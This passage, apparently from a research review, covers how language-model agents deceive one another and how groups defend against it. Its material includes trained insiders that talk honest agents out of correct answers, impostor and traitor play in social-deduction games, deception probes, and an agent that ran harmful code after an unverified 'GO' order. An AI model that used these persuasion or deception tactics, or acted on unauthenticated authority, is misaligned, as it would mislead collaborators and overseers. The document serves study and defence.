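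The formula explains why. The harness keeps an estimate $\lambda$ of how useful the adviser is, starting at 0.5, and compares it with $\tau$, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. If the adviser and the model recommend different actions, the harness follows the adviser only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\tau$. After one piece of advice with a rating $v$ between 0 and 1, the update rule gives

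$$\lambda = 0.5 + \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, the harness follows the adviser only if the rating is above 0.89. Helpful advice got an average rating of 0.54, which raises $\lambda$ only to 0.57. The shopping and coding tasks consist of a single decision, so $\lambda$ cannot build up over repeated advice, even when the adviser is always honest.

The warning raises the overall success rate only if at least 46% of advisers are malicious, and the harness only if at least 32% are. If one adviser in four were malicious, as with the scouts, the success rate would be 76% with no defence, 69% with the warning and 72% with the harness. This comparison counts every failure as equally bad, so someone who cares much more about avoiding a virus than about finding the best download would want a defence at a lower share of malicious advisers.

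The models could judge the advice when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended actions on a scale from −1 to 1, and malicious advice averaged −0.47 while helpful advice averaged 0.54. But the models often followed the malicious advice when nobody asked for a rating. Anthropic similarly believes that its own models have abstract knowledge that sources have motives but don't act on it unprompted.

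### Trusting some sources more than others

An agent can avoid the trade-off only if it can tell sources or claims apart, most simply through an independent check. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the models work as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without valid confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure, so a model that gives in during an argument can still be reliable when it has a clear rule and a fact to check.

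Without such a check, an unsupported claim of authority can be enough to make an agent act. Robinson and colleagues describe a case from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. It had no way to tell from the board whether the sender had the right to give the order.

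When nobody can check a claim, agents can still use the sender's record. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions to help them judge claims. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people who manipulate others risk their reputations. Agents often meet as strangers with no reputation to lose. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gives models a history of each peer's answers and has them judge whom to trust before they answer a new question. This makes trust specific to each source, but the history can mislead, and a patient deceiver of the kind that Sobel described would try to make it do so. When the history made the wrong peer look reliable, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash on a set of exam questions fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5-mini lost less than 5% and stayed above 80%, so a model can use a record without depending on it completely.

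## Can groups of language models agree when some members deceive?

A listener with four scouts only has to decide for itself, but the drivers in a convoy must also agree with each other, so a deceiver can do harm just by preventing agreement. The Byzantine generals protocol prevents this when fewer than a third of the participants are deceivers, but it assumes that the honest ones follow every step exactly. Groups of language models usually try to reach agreement by talking instead.

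### A game with nothing at stake except agreement

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language models to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number and has no reason to prefer it to anyone else's. A round runs as follows:

1. Every agent sends all the others a number and a few sentences of reasoning.
2. Every agent reads these messages and votes to stop or to continue.
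3. The game ends if at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop. Otherwise another round begins, up to a limit of 50.

The group succeeds if every honest agent holds the same number when the game stops, and at least one of them started with it. It can fail by running out of time, or by stopping when the honest agents hold different numbers or all hold a number that none of them started with.

A deceiver may propose any number and invent reasons for it, but must send every agent the same message. All the agents therefore see the same proposed numbers, and ordinary programs with no deceiver among them could agree in one round by adopting the lowest. The language models often failed to agree even without a deceiver.

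| Groups with no deceiver | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All groups | 41.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 15.8% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 67.4% |
| The larger model, told that deceivers may exist | 59.1% |
| The larger model, told that everyone is honest | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4 (both models) | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 (both models) | 33.3% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four deceivers to eight honest agents that ran on the larger model. Even one deceiver made the success rate collapse. Most failed games ran out of time, and groups rarely stopped on a bad number. In the convoy example, the drivers would still be arguing at the junction at nightfall, which is better than all of them driving into the landslide. Everyone can see that time has run out, so the group can fall back on a default.

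The stopping rule probably explains some of these timeouts. Stopping requires two thirds of the votes, which is eight when four of the twelve agents are deceivers. If the deceivers keep voting to continue, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents' instructions also conflict. One line says that all agents must propose the same number to win, and an agent that took this literally would never vote to stop, because a deceiver can always prevent agreement. The voting instructions, however, say that deceivers may never agree and that this is acceptable.

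When a group can succeed only if everyone cooperates, a single deceiver can block it, even after the other members recognise the deceiver. In the hunting game that El Mir and colleagues studied, the share of honest players choosing "stag", the cooperative option, fell from 98% to 43% after one betrayal. Some models stopped cooperating permanently and others kept trying, but the group could not succeed either way.

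The high failure rate without deceivers may not apply to other models or rules. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game that ends as soon as the honest agents hold the same number, whatever it is. Without a deceiver, six models from four families agreed in 77% to 97% of runs, but a seventh, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed in only 46%.

### Dropping the extremes

When the agents only need to settle on a number, each can protect itself by ignoring extreme values. In a rule that Heath LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013, each agent assumes that at most $f$ of the agents it hears from are deceivers. It drops up to $f$ of the highest values above its own and up to $f$ of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest with its own.

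Suppose $f = 1$ and an agent holding 12 hears 10, 11, 13 and 100. It drops 10 and 100 and moves to

$$\frac{11 + 12 + 13}{3} = 12.$$

A plain average of all five numbers would be 29.2. The deceiver could say 13.5 instead of 100, but any number left after trimming must lie between two honest values. If the deceiver's number survives the trimming of high numbers, the agent either dropped a higher one, which must have come from an honest agent, or holds a higher one itself. The deceiver can therefore move the group only within the range of honest values.

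On a sparse network, trimming can itself keep a group divided. Suppose $f = 1$, one camp holds 10 and the other holds 20, and each agent hears only one member of the other camp. Everyone in the first camp drops the single 20, everyone in the second drops the single 10, and no one ever changes value. To rule this out, the network must meet a condition for every way of setting aside up to $f$ agents as possible deceivers and dividing the rest into two camps, with or without a neutral group. In each case, at least one camp must contain an agent that hears at least $f+1$ agents from outside its camp, not counting those set aside. If everyone hears everyone, this requires at least $3f+1$ agents, the same number as for the generals.

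Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a version of this on 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A program removes the $f$ lowest and $f$ highest numbers each agent receives, and the model then chooses the agent's next number itself instead of averaging. Games last a fixed number of rounds, with no vote to stop. The table shows how often all the honest agents ended on the same number when every agent could receive messages from every other. Each figure comes from ten runs.

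| Deceivers | No filter | Filter that drops six numbers from each end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even in groups with no deceivers. Dropping twelve numbers leaves each agent with only a few from the middle of the range, so part of the benefit must come from giving a small model an easier task. The deceivers were also easy to defeat, because they were instructed to push towards the top or bottom of the range and didn't know about the filter. This is probably why the filter kept working with more deceivers than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas note that a deceiver could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

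On a sparser network that passed the test for up to four deceivers, the honest agents usually agreed without a filter, and adding a filter made little difference.

### Listening to the most confident

Agents can't average answers such as "go north" and "go south", so they need another way to weigh each other's answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed using confidence. Each agent gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then takes the answer with the highest average confidence.

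Zheng and colleagues report that this method works even when six of seven agents are faulty, far beyond the classical limit of one third. But the faulty agents were weaker models that made mistakes, and each test used ten questions chosen because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones don't. When every agent was connected to every other, using their stated confidence raised average accuracy on safety questions only from 26% to 30%. A second version reached 100% by estimating confidence from the models' internal activity, which requires access to the internals of every agent, including the deceivers.

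A deceiver can claim to be certain. Suppose three honest scouts say "go north" with confidence 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and a deceiver says "go south" with confidence 1. All three honest scouts adopt the deceiver's answer. Even if they didn't, south would win by 1 to 0.8, because the rule compares the average confidence in each answer, not the number of scouts who gave it.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection on competition mathematics problems. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem when working alone. After they exchanged answers with three deceivers that always claimed a confidence of 1, confidence weighting reduced their accuracy to 10%.

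In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent judges the answers it receives and ignores any confidence the sender claims. It discards up to a fixed number of the answers it rates below its own, then reconsiders its own answer using the rest. The same four agents kept an accuracy of 93%, far better than 10%, but they would have scored 100% by ignoring every other agent. The method also depends on the receiver's judgement, since an agent that is confidently wrong may discard the correct answers. The deceivers in this test only submitted wrong answers from a weaker model and did not adapt their arguments to the listeners.

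### An insider trained to persuade

Ju and colleagues studied a deceiver that does adapt, a small language model trained to mislead three honest agents while posing as an ordinary fourth member of the group. In the number game, it tried to keep the others from agreeing. In a debate, the four agents discussed a multiple-choice question for three rounds, and the deceiver argued for a particular wrong answer. Only the honest agents' final votes counted, so the deceiver could win only by changing their minds.

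The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B. In the number game, the insider cut their rate of agreement from 46% to 14%, while an untrained model instructed to disrupt the group cut it to 32%. In the debate, the insider cut the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%, compared with 43% under the strongest earlier attack. A language model that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13% of debates, and it accused somebody in 20.5% of the debates that had no insider.

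In one debate, the agents were asked for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An honest agent had correctly answered 10. The insider wrote out the addition, gave the total as 12 and announced that the group had reached a consensus. The honest agent then agreed with this calculation and changed its answer to 12.

These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary team, because one of the three honest agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible. The effect also varied between models. In the number game, the same insider reduced agreement from 96% to 21% for one model and only from 94% to 75% for another, where it did no better than simpler attacks.

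Ju and colleagues adapted the three defences described above to both tasks. The debate has no extremes to drop, so there the trimming rule hides the dissenting answer with the least support. The confidence rule uses the probability that a model gives to its own answer, so an agent can't just claim to be certain. In the debate, they also tried a fourth defence that trained the honest agents to stick to the answers they gave when no insider was present.

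| Defence | Agreement, no insider | Agreement, insider | Debate accuracy, no insider | Debate accuracy, insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 14% | 69% | 25% |
| Trimming | not tested | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| Measured confidence | 72% | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| Receiver's own judgement | 25% | 14% | 68% | 37% |
| Training the honest agents | not tested | not tested | 71% | 69% |

The three filters recovered less than half of the accuracy lost in the debate. In the number game, only trimming helped against the insider. Training the honest agents restored almost all the lost accuracy and also worked against an earlier attack that the training hadn't included.

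But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the insider against any of these defences, so it couldn't adapt to them. Training the agents may also have made them stubborn, because it rewards them for keeping the answer they would have given without the insider, even if that answer was wrong. The trained agents did no worse in ordinary debates, but a better test would be a hidden profile, in which most of the agents ought to change their minds.

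### Do the classical guarantees still apply?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language models. The models' outputs are random, nobody can verify their reasoning, and the number of compromised agents can grow as one agent corrupts another.

Randomness is the weakest of these reasons, because an ordinary program can count votes, check signatures and trim extreme numbers whatever the model does. The theorems concern participants that follow such a program, so they don't cover a group that only chats. Anand and Pappas similarly describe the failures they saw without filtering as a gap between what prompted models do and what a suitable rule could achieve.

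However, a program can count votes only if it can identify matching ones, and honest agents may express the same reason in different words. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) studied deceivers who gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning behind it. A filter that compared meanings caught at most 8% of these attacks when set to reject 5% of honest answers, because the honest explanations differed more from one another than from the attacks. A stricter answer format made the honest answers about twenty times more alike, so attacks stood out. Agents in a convoy should therefore vote by choosing "north" or "south" rather than by writing paragraphs of advice.

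Deceivers can also exploit the counting rule. Xu and colleagues found this flaw in their own protocol. When eight honest agents split 5 to 3, two deceivers could join the minority to make the count 5 to 5, and the published tie-break rule then certified the minority's verdict. Requiring a clear margin fixed this.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. If seven agents are each independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 3.3% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding agents doesn't help. Language models fall between these two cases. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model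 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Using a variety of models may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can also fail together because they have all read the same faulty document.

None of this contradicts the generals' theorem, which guarantees agreement but not that the agreed answer is true. When models share errors, their majority answer is weaker evidence of the truth.

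### When honest agents change their minds

Persuasion undermines that step too. Suppose seven scouts have each seen which road is open and two of them are deceivers, so the true reports win 5 to 2. If the deceivers persuade two honest scouts to switch before the vote, the wrong road wins 4 to 3. Every signature is valid and every driver counts the same votes, but the convoy drives into the landslide. The protocol cannot distinguish a persuaded scout from one who reported the wrong road from the start.

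Telling agents to care about accuracy doesn't reliably stop them from abandoning correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that promising agents in a debate a payoff for correct answers didn't significantly reduce how often they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. A protocol can instead collect everyone's answer before the discussion begins, when a deceiver controls only its own vote, but the group then loses any corrections that discussion would have brought. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when at least one peer had the right answer, adopting a peer's answer helped agents more often than it hurt them.

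An agent that gives in to its peers may still have the information that supported its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, then had three scripted peers insist on a wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of agents gave in. Ni and Zou then searched the models' internal activity for the unstated intermediate step, which is Spain in this example. In three of the four models, they found clear traces of it in agents that had given in. They don't treat these traces as beliefs, and the same agents also represented the country behind the wrong answer. Even so, agents that appear to agree may have changed their minds less than their answers suggest.

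Keeping an agent's first answer in view can make it much less likely to give in. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the share of agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89% for one model. A convoy could record what each scout saw before anyone starts arguing, and let the drivers consult those records when they vote. The records would not help if the scouts had been misled before they looked, for example by a false map they had all studied.

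## Which existing benchmarks come closest?

A benchmark that matched the two-roads problem would have a team that must communicate to do a shared job, hidden roles, claims that others can check, and a deceiver that adapts. The table shows how nine environments score on these points. The last, Among Us, is a video game in which a spaceship's crew carries out repairs while impostors among them kill crew members. Researchers use text versions of it.

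| Environment | Is communication necessary? | Is there a shared task besides finding the deceiver? | Are roles hidden? | Can claims be checked? | Does the deceiver adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues' tasks | In one task; the other has no messages | Yes | No | There are no false claims | Yes, in training |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task | No, but it helps a little | Yes | Yes | Partly, where views overlap | Yes, in training |
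| Rescue the General | There are no messages | Yes | Yes | There are no claims | Yes, in training |
| Hidden Agenda | No, agents only vote | Yes | Yes | There are no claims | Yes, in training |
| SMAC-Talk | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, but enemies move | Within a battle |
| Consensus game | Yes | Yes, agreeing on a number | Yes | No, a proposal is neither true nor false | Within a game |
| Avalon | Yes, to use Merlin's knowledge | Barely; a mission succeeds if nobody sabotages it | Yes | Partly, against votes and missions | Within a game |
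| Werewolf or Mafia | Only if there is a detective | No | Yes | Partly, when the game reveals roles | Within a game |
| Among Us | Only for voting | Yes, but players do their tasks alone | Yes | Partly, against what others saw | Within a game |

"Within a game" means that the deceiver is a language model that can adjust its story to what the others say but doesn't train against them. None of the nine environments meets all five conditions. Anthropic's scouts experiment meets the first four, but its deceiver follows a script.

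Avalon, Werewolf and Among Us are social deduction games, in which players with hidden roles talk, accuse and vote. They have become a popular way to test deception in language models. In most of these games the main job is to find the liar, whereas the driver in the two-roads problem wants to find the open road and may never need to know who lied.

### The Among Us sandbox

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game *Among Us* with five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks. Impostors kill crewmates and pretend to do tasks. When somebody reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eliminate. The crewmates win by finishing every task or eliminating both impostors, and the impostors win if they outnumber the crewmates or if 50 steps pass. The prompts explain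 the rules and each player's goal but give no advice on how to deceive.

Over 2,054 games with players drawn from 18 models, each model earned two ratings of the kind that chess players have, one as an impostor ("deception") and one as a crewmate ("detection"). An impostor with rating $R_i$ who faces crewmates with an average rating of $R_c$ should win with probability

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_c - R_i)/400}},$$

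so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. After each game, the rating moves by 32 times the difference between the result (1 or 0) and $E_i$. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the rest, but smaller models that don't reason did about as well as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection.

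However, the ratings measure who wins, and a crew can win by finishing its tasks without suspecting the right player. A model also makes up half of the impostor side but only a fifth of the crew, so its skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate. Even if the better models had improved equally in both roles, their crewmate ratings would be closer together than their impostor ratings. Another 400 games between Llama 3.3 and the smaller Phi-4 seem to avoid this problem because all the players on each side were the same model. Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 as a crewmate, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

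### Can a probe tell who is lying?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also used the sandbox to test probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on examples from outside the game, such as answers from a model told to pretend to be dishonest, and applied them to Phi-4 as it played. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random deceptive output above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. One probe scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

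These scores are high, but the probe may have detected the impostor role rather than lying. The post that announced the sandbox, also titled *Among Us*, acknowledges that the labels for deception and for being an impostor were almost identical. Crewmates almost never lied, so the games contained hardly any cases that could separate the two explanations.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) created the missing cases. Its sandbox data label the speaker's role and the truth of the statement separately. The researchers produced 1,616 examples of lying crewmates by replaying game situations and instructing the model to assert a particular falsehood. A probe that only detects impostors would class all of these examples as honest.

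Detecting deception is also easier than preventing it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso adjusted features of Llama's internal activity associated with honesty, but small adjustments didn't change how the impostors played, and large ones made them hallucinate. The method may have been at fault, since *Four Bridges* cites later work that did suppress impostors' deception by extracting a direction for honesty from the model's activity and applying it selectively.

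### What do impostors say?

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studied the language of 1,100 Among Us games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. All the players ran on Llama 3.2. Gemini, another language model, classified 34,882 statements by purpose and labeled 98% as directives, such as a proposal to check a particular room next. Impostors made factual assertions slightly more often than crewmates (1.7% of their statements compared with 0.5%), mostly to deny or explain something.

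The 98% is hard to reconcile with the reliability check. Gemini labelled every statement three times, and all three labels matched for only 40.9% of statements. If each run had classed 98% as directives, all three would have matched for at least 94%. At least one run must have classed far fewer statements as directives.

Gemini was more consistent when it sorted deceptive statements by type, giving the same label all three times in 87.2% of cases. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, made up 91.2% of the statements, and outright falsehoods only 2.2%. Impostors equivocated more in games with more eliminations, but no type of deception reliably predicted who won. Some of this equivocation may have been innocent, because the scheme has no category for honest statements and the results include crewmates. A crewmate who truthfully said they hadn't seen much could have counted as equivocating.

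Models rarely tell outright lies in other games too, which makes false messages hard to study. A game can run for hours and produce very few, whereas in the scouts experiment the designer sets the rate of false messages.

### Three traitors among ten agents

In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), language models play what is essentially Mafia, with three traitors and seven faithful agents. The traitors win once they equal or outnumber the faithful. Each agent keeps notes on its suspicions and past events. All the agents in a game ran on the same model, and each model played ten games.

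| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traitors who survived to the end | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |

GPT-4o looks like the best deceiver and the worst detector, and Curvo suggests that deception may improve faster than detection as models advance. But the two rows describe the same contests from opposite sides, and the traitors survive if the faithful vote badly, whether or not the traitors deceive them skillfully.

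If every vote eliminated a random player, about 65% of traitors would survive, so GPT-4o's faithful agents did worse than chance and those of the other two models did better. In the first vote, a faithful agent chooses among eight players, three of them traitors, so guessing would be right 37.5% of the time. GPT-4o's 10% is so far below this that something must have drawn votes towards innocent players. The traitors always voted as a bloc, and the faithful may have joined them. To test this, Curvo would need to run games with GPT-4o traitors and faithful agents that run on another model, and the reverse.

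### Winning because the others break the rules

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, for which 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games. Only Secret Mafia had deceivers. Its players are two mafiosi, two ordinary villagers, a detective, and a doctor who can protect one player each night. The agents played 6,214 games of Secret Mafia, including 882 in the final stage.

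In the final stage, 50.3% of games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move or an attempt to protect a player who was already dead. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 of those, an opponent's error ended the game. Among the top agents, games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. The ranking therefore measures agents' ability to follow the rules more than their ability to deceive or detect deception.

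The rules also favour the mafia. After the first night, two mafiosi face three other players. Suppose the town votes at random and gets no benefit from the doctor or the detective. It wins only if it eliminates a mafioso on the first day and the other on the second, which has probability

$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{15} \approx 13\%.$$

One team's agent at first won 16% of its games as a villager, close to these odds, and 88% to 96% as a mafioso. Improvements raised its villager win rate to 60% but left its mafia win rate in the same range. A mafia facing random voters would win about 88% of the time, so a win rate that high is no evidence of skilful lying. Several teams found their models reluctant to lie outright as mafiosi.

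The organisers have since released a fixed set of opponents that rarely make fatal errors. A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against them, with roles in their normal proportions. The organisers also suggest that another competition's ranking mostly measures who survives other agents' mistakes if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

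### Avalon with a memory

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* covers 188 games of Avalon between copies of GPT-5.1. In the longest series, five agents with fixed names played 50 games in a row. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another to use in later games.

The agents formed reputations and acted on them. After 20 games, Alice and Diana were the players the others had praised most. Over the next 30 games, they filled 150 places on approved missions, 46% more than the 103 filled by the two least praised players. But roles were reassigned at random before each game, so Alice's honesty as a loyal knight in one game was no evidence that she was loyal in the next. A good record is informative in Sobel's model because a friend stays a friend, whereas in this version of Avalon only an agent's habits carry over, such as talking differently when it is a deceiver.

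The notes suggest that agents noticed such habits. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games he played on the good side and never after games he played as a deceiver. They wrote this after learning his role, though, so it may be hindsight, and doesn't show that they could recognise the habit before the roles were revealed. Some agents did see the danger of relying on past games. In game 35, Bob warned that they were a trap if a trusted player had become a deceiver.

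Memory may have helped the good side a little. In two sets of 60 games each, with five to ten players, the deceivers won 67% of games when agents had memory and 80% when they didn't, a gap of less than two standard errors. The good side won 8 of the 20 five-player games in these sets (40%), compared with the two thirds it could win by playing optimally with private channels.

Reasoning for longer made deceivers more patient. In 9 of 12 games at the medium and high reasoning settings, they let an early mission succeed to build trust, compared with 27 of 76 at the low setting. Sobel's theory predicts this behavior from a far-sighted enemy. Twelve games is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

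### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents with 28 games between people recruited online. Each agent game had ten players, two of them mafiosi, and the agents could speak whenever they chose, as in a group chat. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript with the roles of eliminated players removed and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one suspect was a mafioso. Random guessing would identify at least one in about 38% of the models' games and 40% of the human ones.

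| Transcript up to | GPT-4o's games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All days | 52% | 59% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people regardless of the day, but their own figures for day 4 show the opposite. The overall gap of 6 points is also smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points even if we treat every row as a separate set of games. The rows actually repeat the same games at different stages, so the evidence is weaker still.

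Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's, so the detector's inputs differed greatly. The detector also relied on what the bystanders said and how they voted, so the same mafiosi would be harder to spot among less perceptive bystanders. A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same games, give each the mafia roles in turn, and record whom the human players suspect.

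### Better at deceiving or at detecting?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that the strongest models stood out at deceiving others but not at detecting deception. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) found that the two abilities rise together. In their game, five players go on three missions and secretly choose before each one whether to cooperate or defect. They pass around a hand of cards, each playing one that helps or harms the mission, and see the played cards only after shuffling. A cooperator sometimes has only harmful cards to choose from, which gives defectors an excuse. After each mission, the cooperators can accuse someone.

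Across 12 models and more than 1,000 games, models that accused more accurately also tended to sabotage more successfully. The accusation score depends on each model's own accusations, so it is better evidence about detection than the whole crew's result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector, but it cooperated 95% of the time, and nearly all its defections came from two of the ten stories that Olson and colleagues used to frame the game. One is a fantasy quest, and in the other the players are criminals and the defector is helping undercover police. Claude's skill at deception in other settings, such as a hospital or a bank, is therefore almost untested.

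A simple model shows what such experiments can and can't establish. Let $D_i$ be model $i$'s skill as a deceiver, $T_j$ the skill of a team that runs on model $j$, and $b$ the advantage that the rules give to deceivers. Suppose that the deceivers win with log-odds

$$b + D_i - T_j.$$

If the same model plays both sides, as in *The Traitors*, researchers can estimate only $b + D_i - T_i$, so the high survival rate of GPT-4o's traitors could come from skill at deceiving (a large $D$) or weakness at detecting (a small $T$). If every model plays against every other, researchers can rank the models separately as deceivers and as detectors. They still can't say that a model is better at deceiving than at detecting in absolute terms, because changing the rules to favour deceivers would make every model look like a better liar.

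Only relative claims make sense, such as that newer models have improved more at deceiving than at detecting deception. The Among Us ratings suggest this, but LieCraft's results don't. Neither covers a model released after mid-2025, so it is unknown whether the claim holds for current models.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem. As of February 2026, it had run about 31,500 games of eight-player Werewolf with leading models. A model's raw win rate depends partly on whether it drew a lucky role or strong teammates, so *Game Arena* estimates each model's skill separately as a werewolf, seer (another name for the detective), doctor and ordinary villager.

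### Have the models read the strategy guide?

People have written a lot about how to play Among Us, Werewolf and Avalon, and language models have probably been trained on much of it. A reader of the post on the Among Us sandbox objected that a model may lie as an impostor because its training text describes impostors as lying. The reader suggested calling the roles "role a" and "role b" and replacing "kill" with "tag out". Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that the game is probably in the models' training data, but reply that each situation still requires a new lie.

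Olson and colleagues' LieCraft has new rules and sets the same game in ten different stories. The story alone made a large difference. Qwen2.5 chose to cooperate 12% of the time in the fantasy quest and 95% when the players were handling insurance claims. A model's willingness to deceive in Among Us may therefore be a poor predictor of what it would do at work. As in Among Us, most models in LieCraft mainly steered the discussion or shifted blame, and seldom told direct falsehoods.

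A capable model may still recognise Werewolf when the roles have new names, because the structure of the game is the same. Changing the rules is a stronger test of whether a model is playing from memory. *Game Arena* lets researchers swap the rules for discussion and voting, and *The Traitors* has a setting that keeps the roles of eliminated players secret. An unfamiliar rule should lower the performance of a model that plays from memory more than that of one that works out its strategy. Researchers would also need to measure how much harder the new rule makes the game for anyone, for example by having the same people play both versions.

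### When accusing replaces working together

A more basic problem for studying teams is that players in these games do little together except accuse one another. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, the number of eliminations predicted whether the crew would win, but the number and length of discussions did not. Werewolf players have no shared task besides accusing one another, so a village can win without anyone judging a claim.

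*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game of Werewolf played by a model that had trained on Werewolf for 180 steps. The model's seer announced that one player was innocent and accused two others of targeting a villager named Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. All four voted for one of the accused, who was indeed a werewolf. Following a genuine seer is sensible, but a werewolf can also claim to be the seer. The model also copied another player in a game it hadn't trained on. Playing as the deceiver, it repeated an honest player's clue and accusation, and the players voted out somebody innocent.

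Researchers can score individual statements rather than only the final result. *QUACK* (2026) uses the game's logs to reconstruct where each agent went, then checks every claim in the discussion against that record. It can flag an accusation that the speaker had no evidence for, or a player's false claim to have been in a room. *WOLF* (2025) analyses deception statement by statement in 100 games of Werewolf. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into a three-dimensional world, where agents can also mislead others by how they move.

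Another approach is to score beliefs. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,224 accusations and expressions of suspicion from 200 seven-player games of Werewolf. Forty versions of open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, judged the players from an honest villager's point of view. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to 3 (surely a wolf), then read the message and reported how much its belief had changed.

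A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points when the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. It also made the accuser look more innocent in both cases. When the model already trusted the accuser, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points for villager accusers and 0.96 for wolf accusers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as credulity, since the models believed trusted wolves as readily as trusted villagers. But a rational observer who trusted two players equally would also give equal weight to equally plausible accusations from them, so any mistake was in trusting the wolf in the first place.

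The results for distrusted accusers are easier to interpret, and they show a difference between larger and smaller models that a win rate would not. When a wolf they already suspected accused somebody, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the accused (by 0.12 points) and more suspicious of the wolf (by 0.47). Models with up to 4 billion parameters became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the wolf, so they were swayed by a player they had just rated as a probable wolf.

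### Choosing a benchmark

| Question | Most suitable benchmark |
|---|---|
| How much do false reports harm an agent that depends on them? | Anthropic's scouts experiment |
| Can a group agree despite a deceiver? | The consensus game |
| Will a model choose to deceive, and in what setting? | LieCraft |
| Can a probe detect a lie? | The Among Us sandbox, with role and truth labelled separately as in *Telling FIBS* |
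| How do accusations change beliefs? | Yang and colleagues' Werewolf test |
| Which models play hidden roles best? | *Game Arena*, with a separate score for each role |
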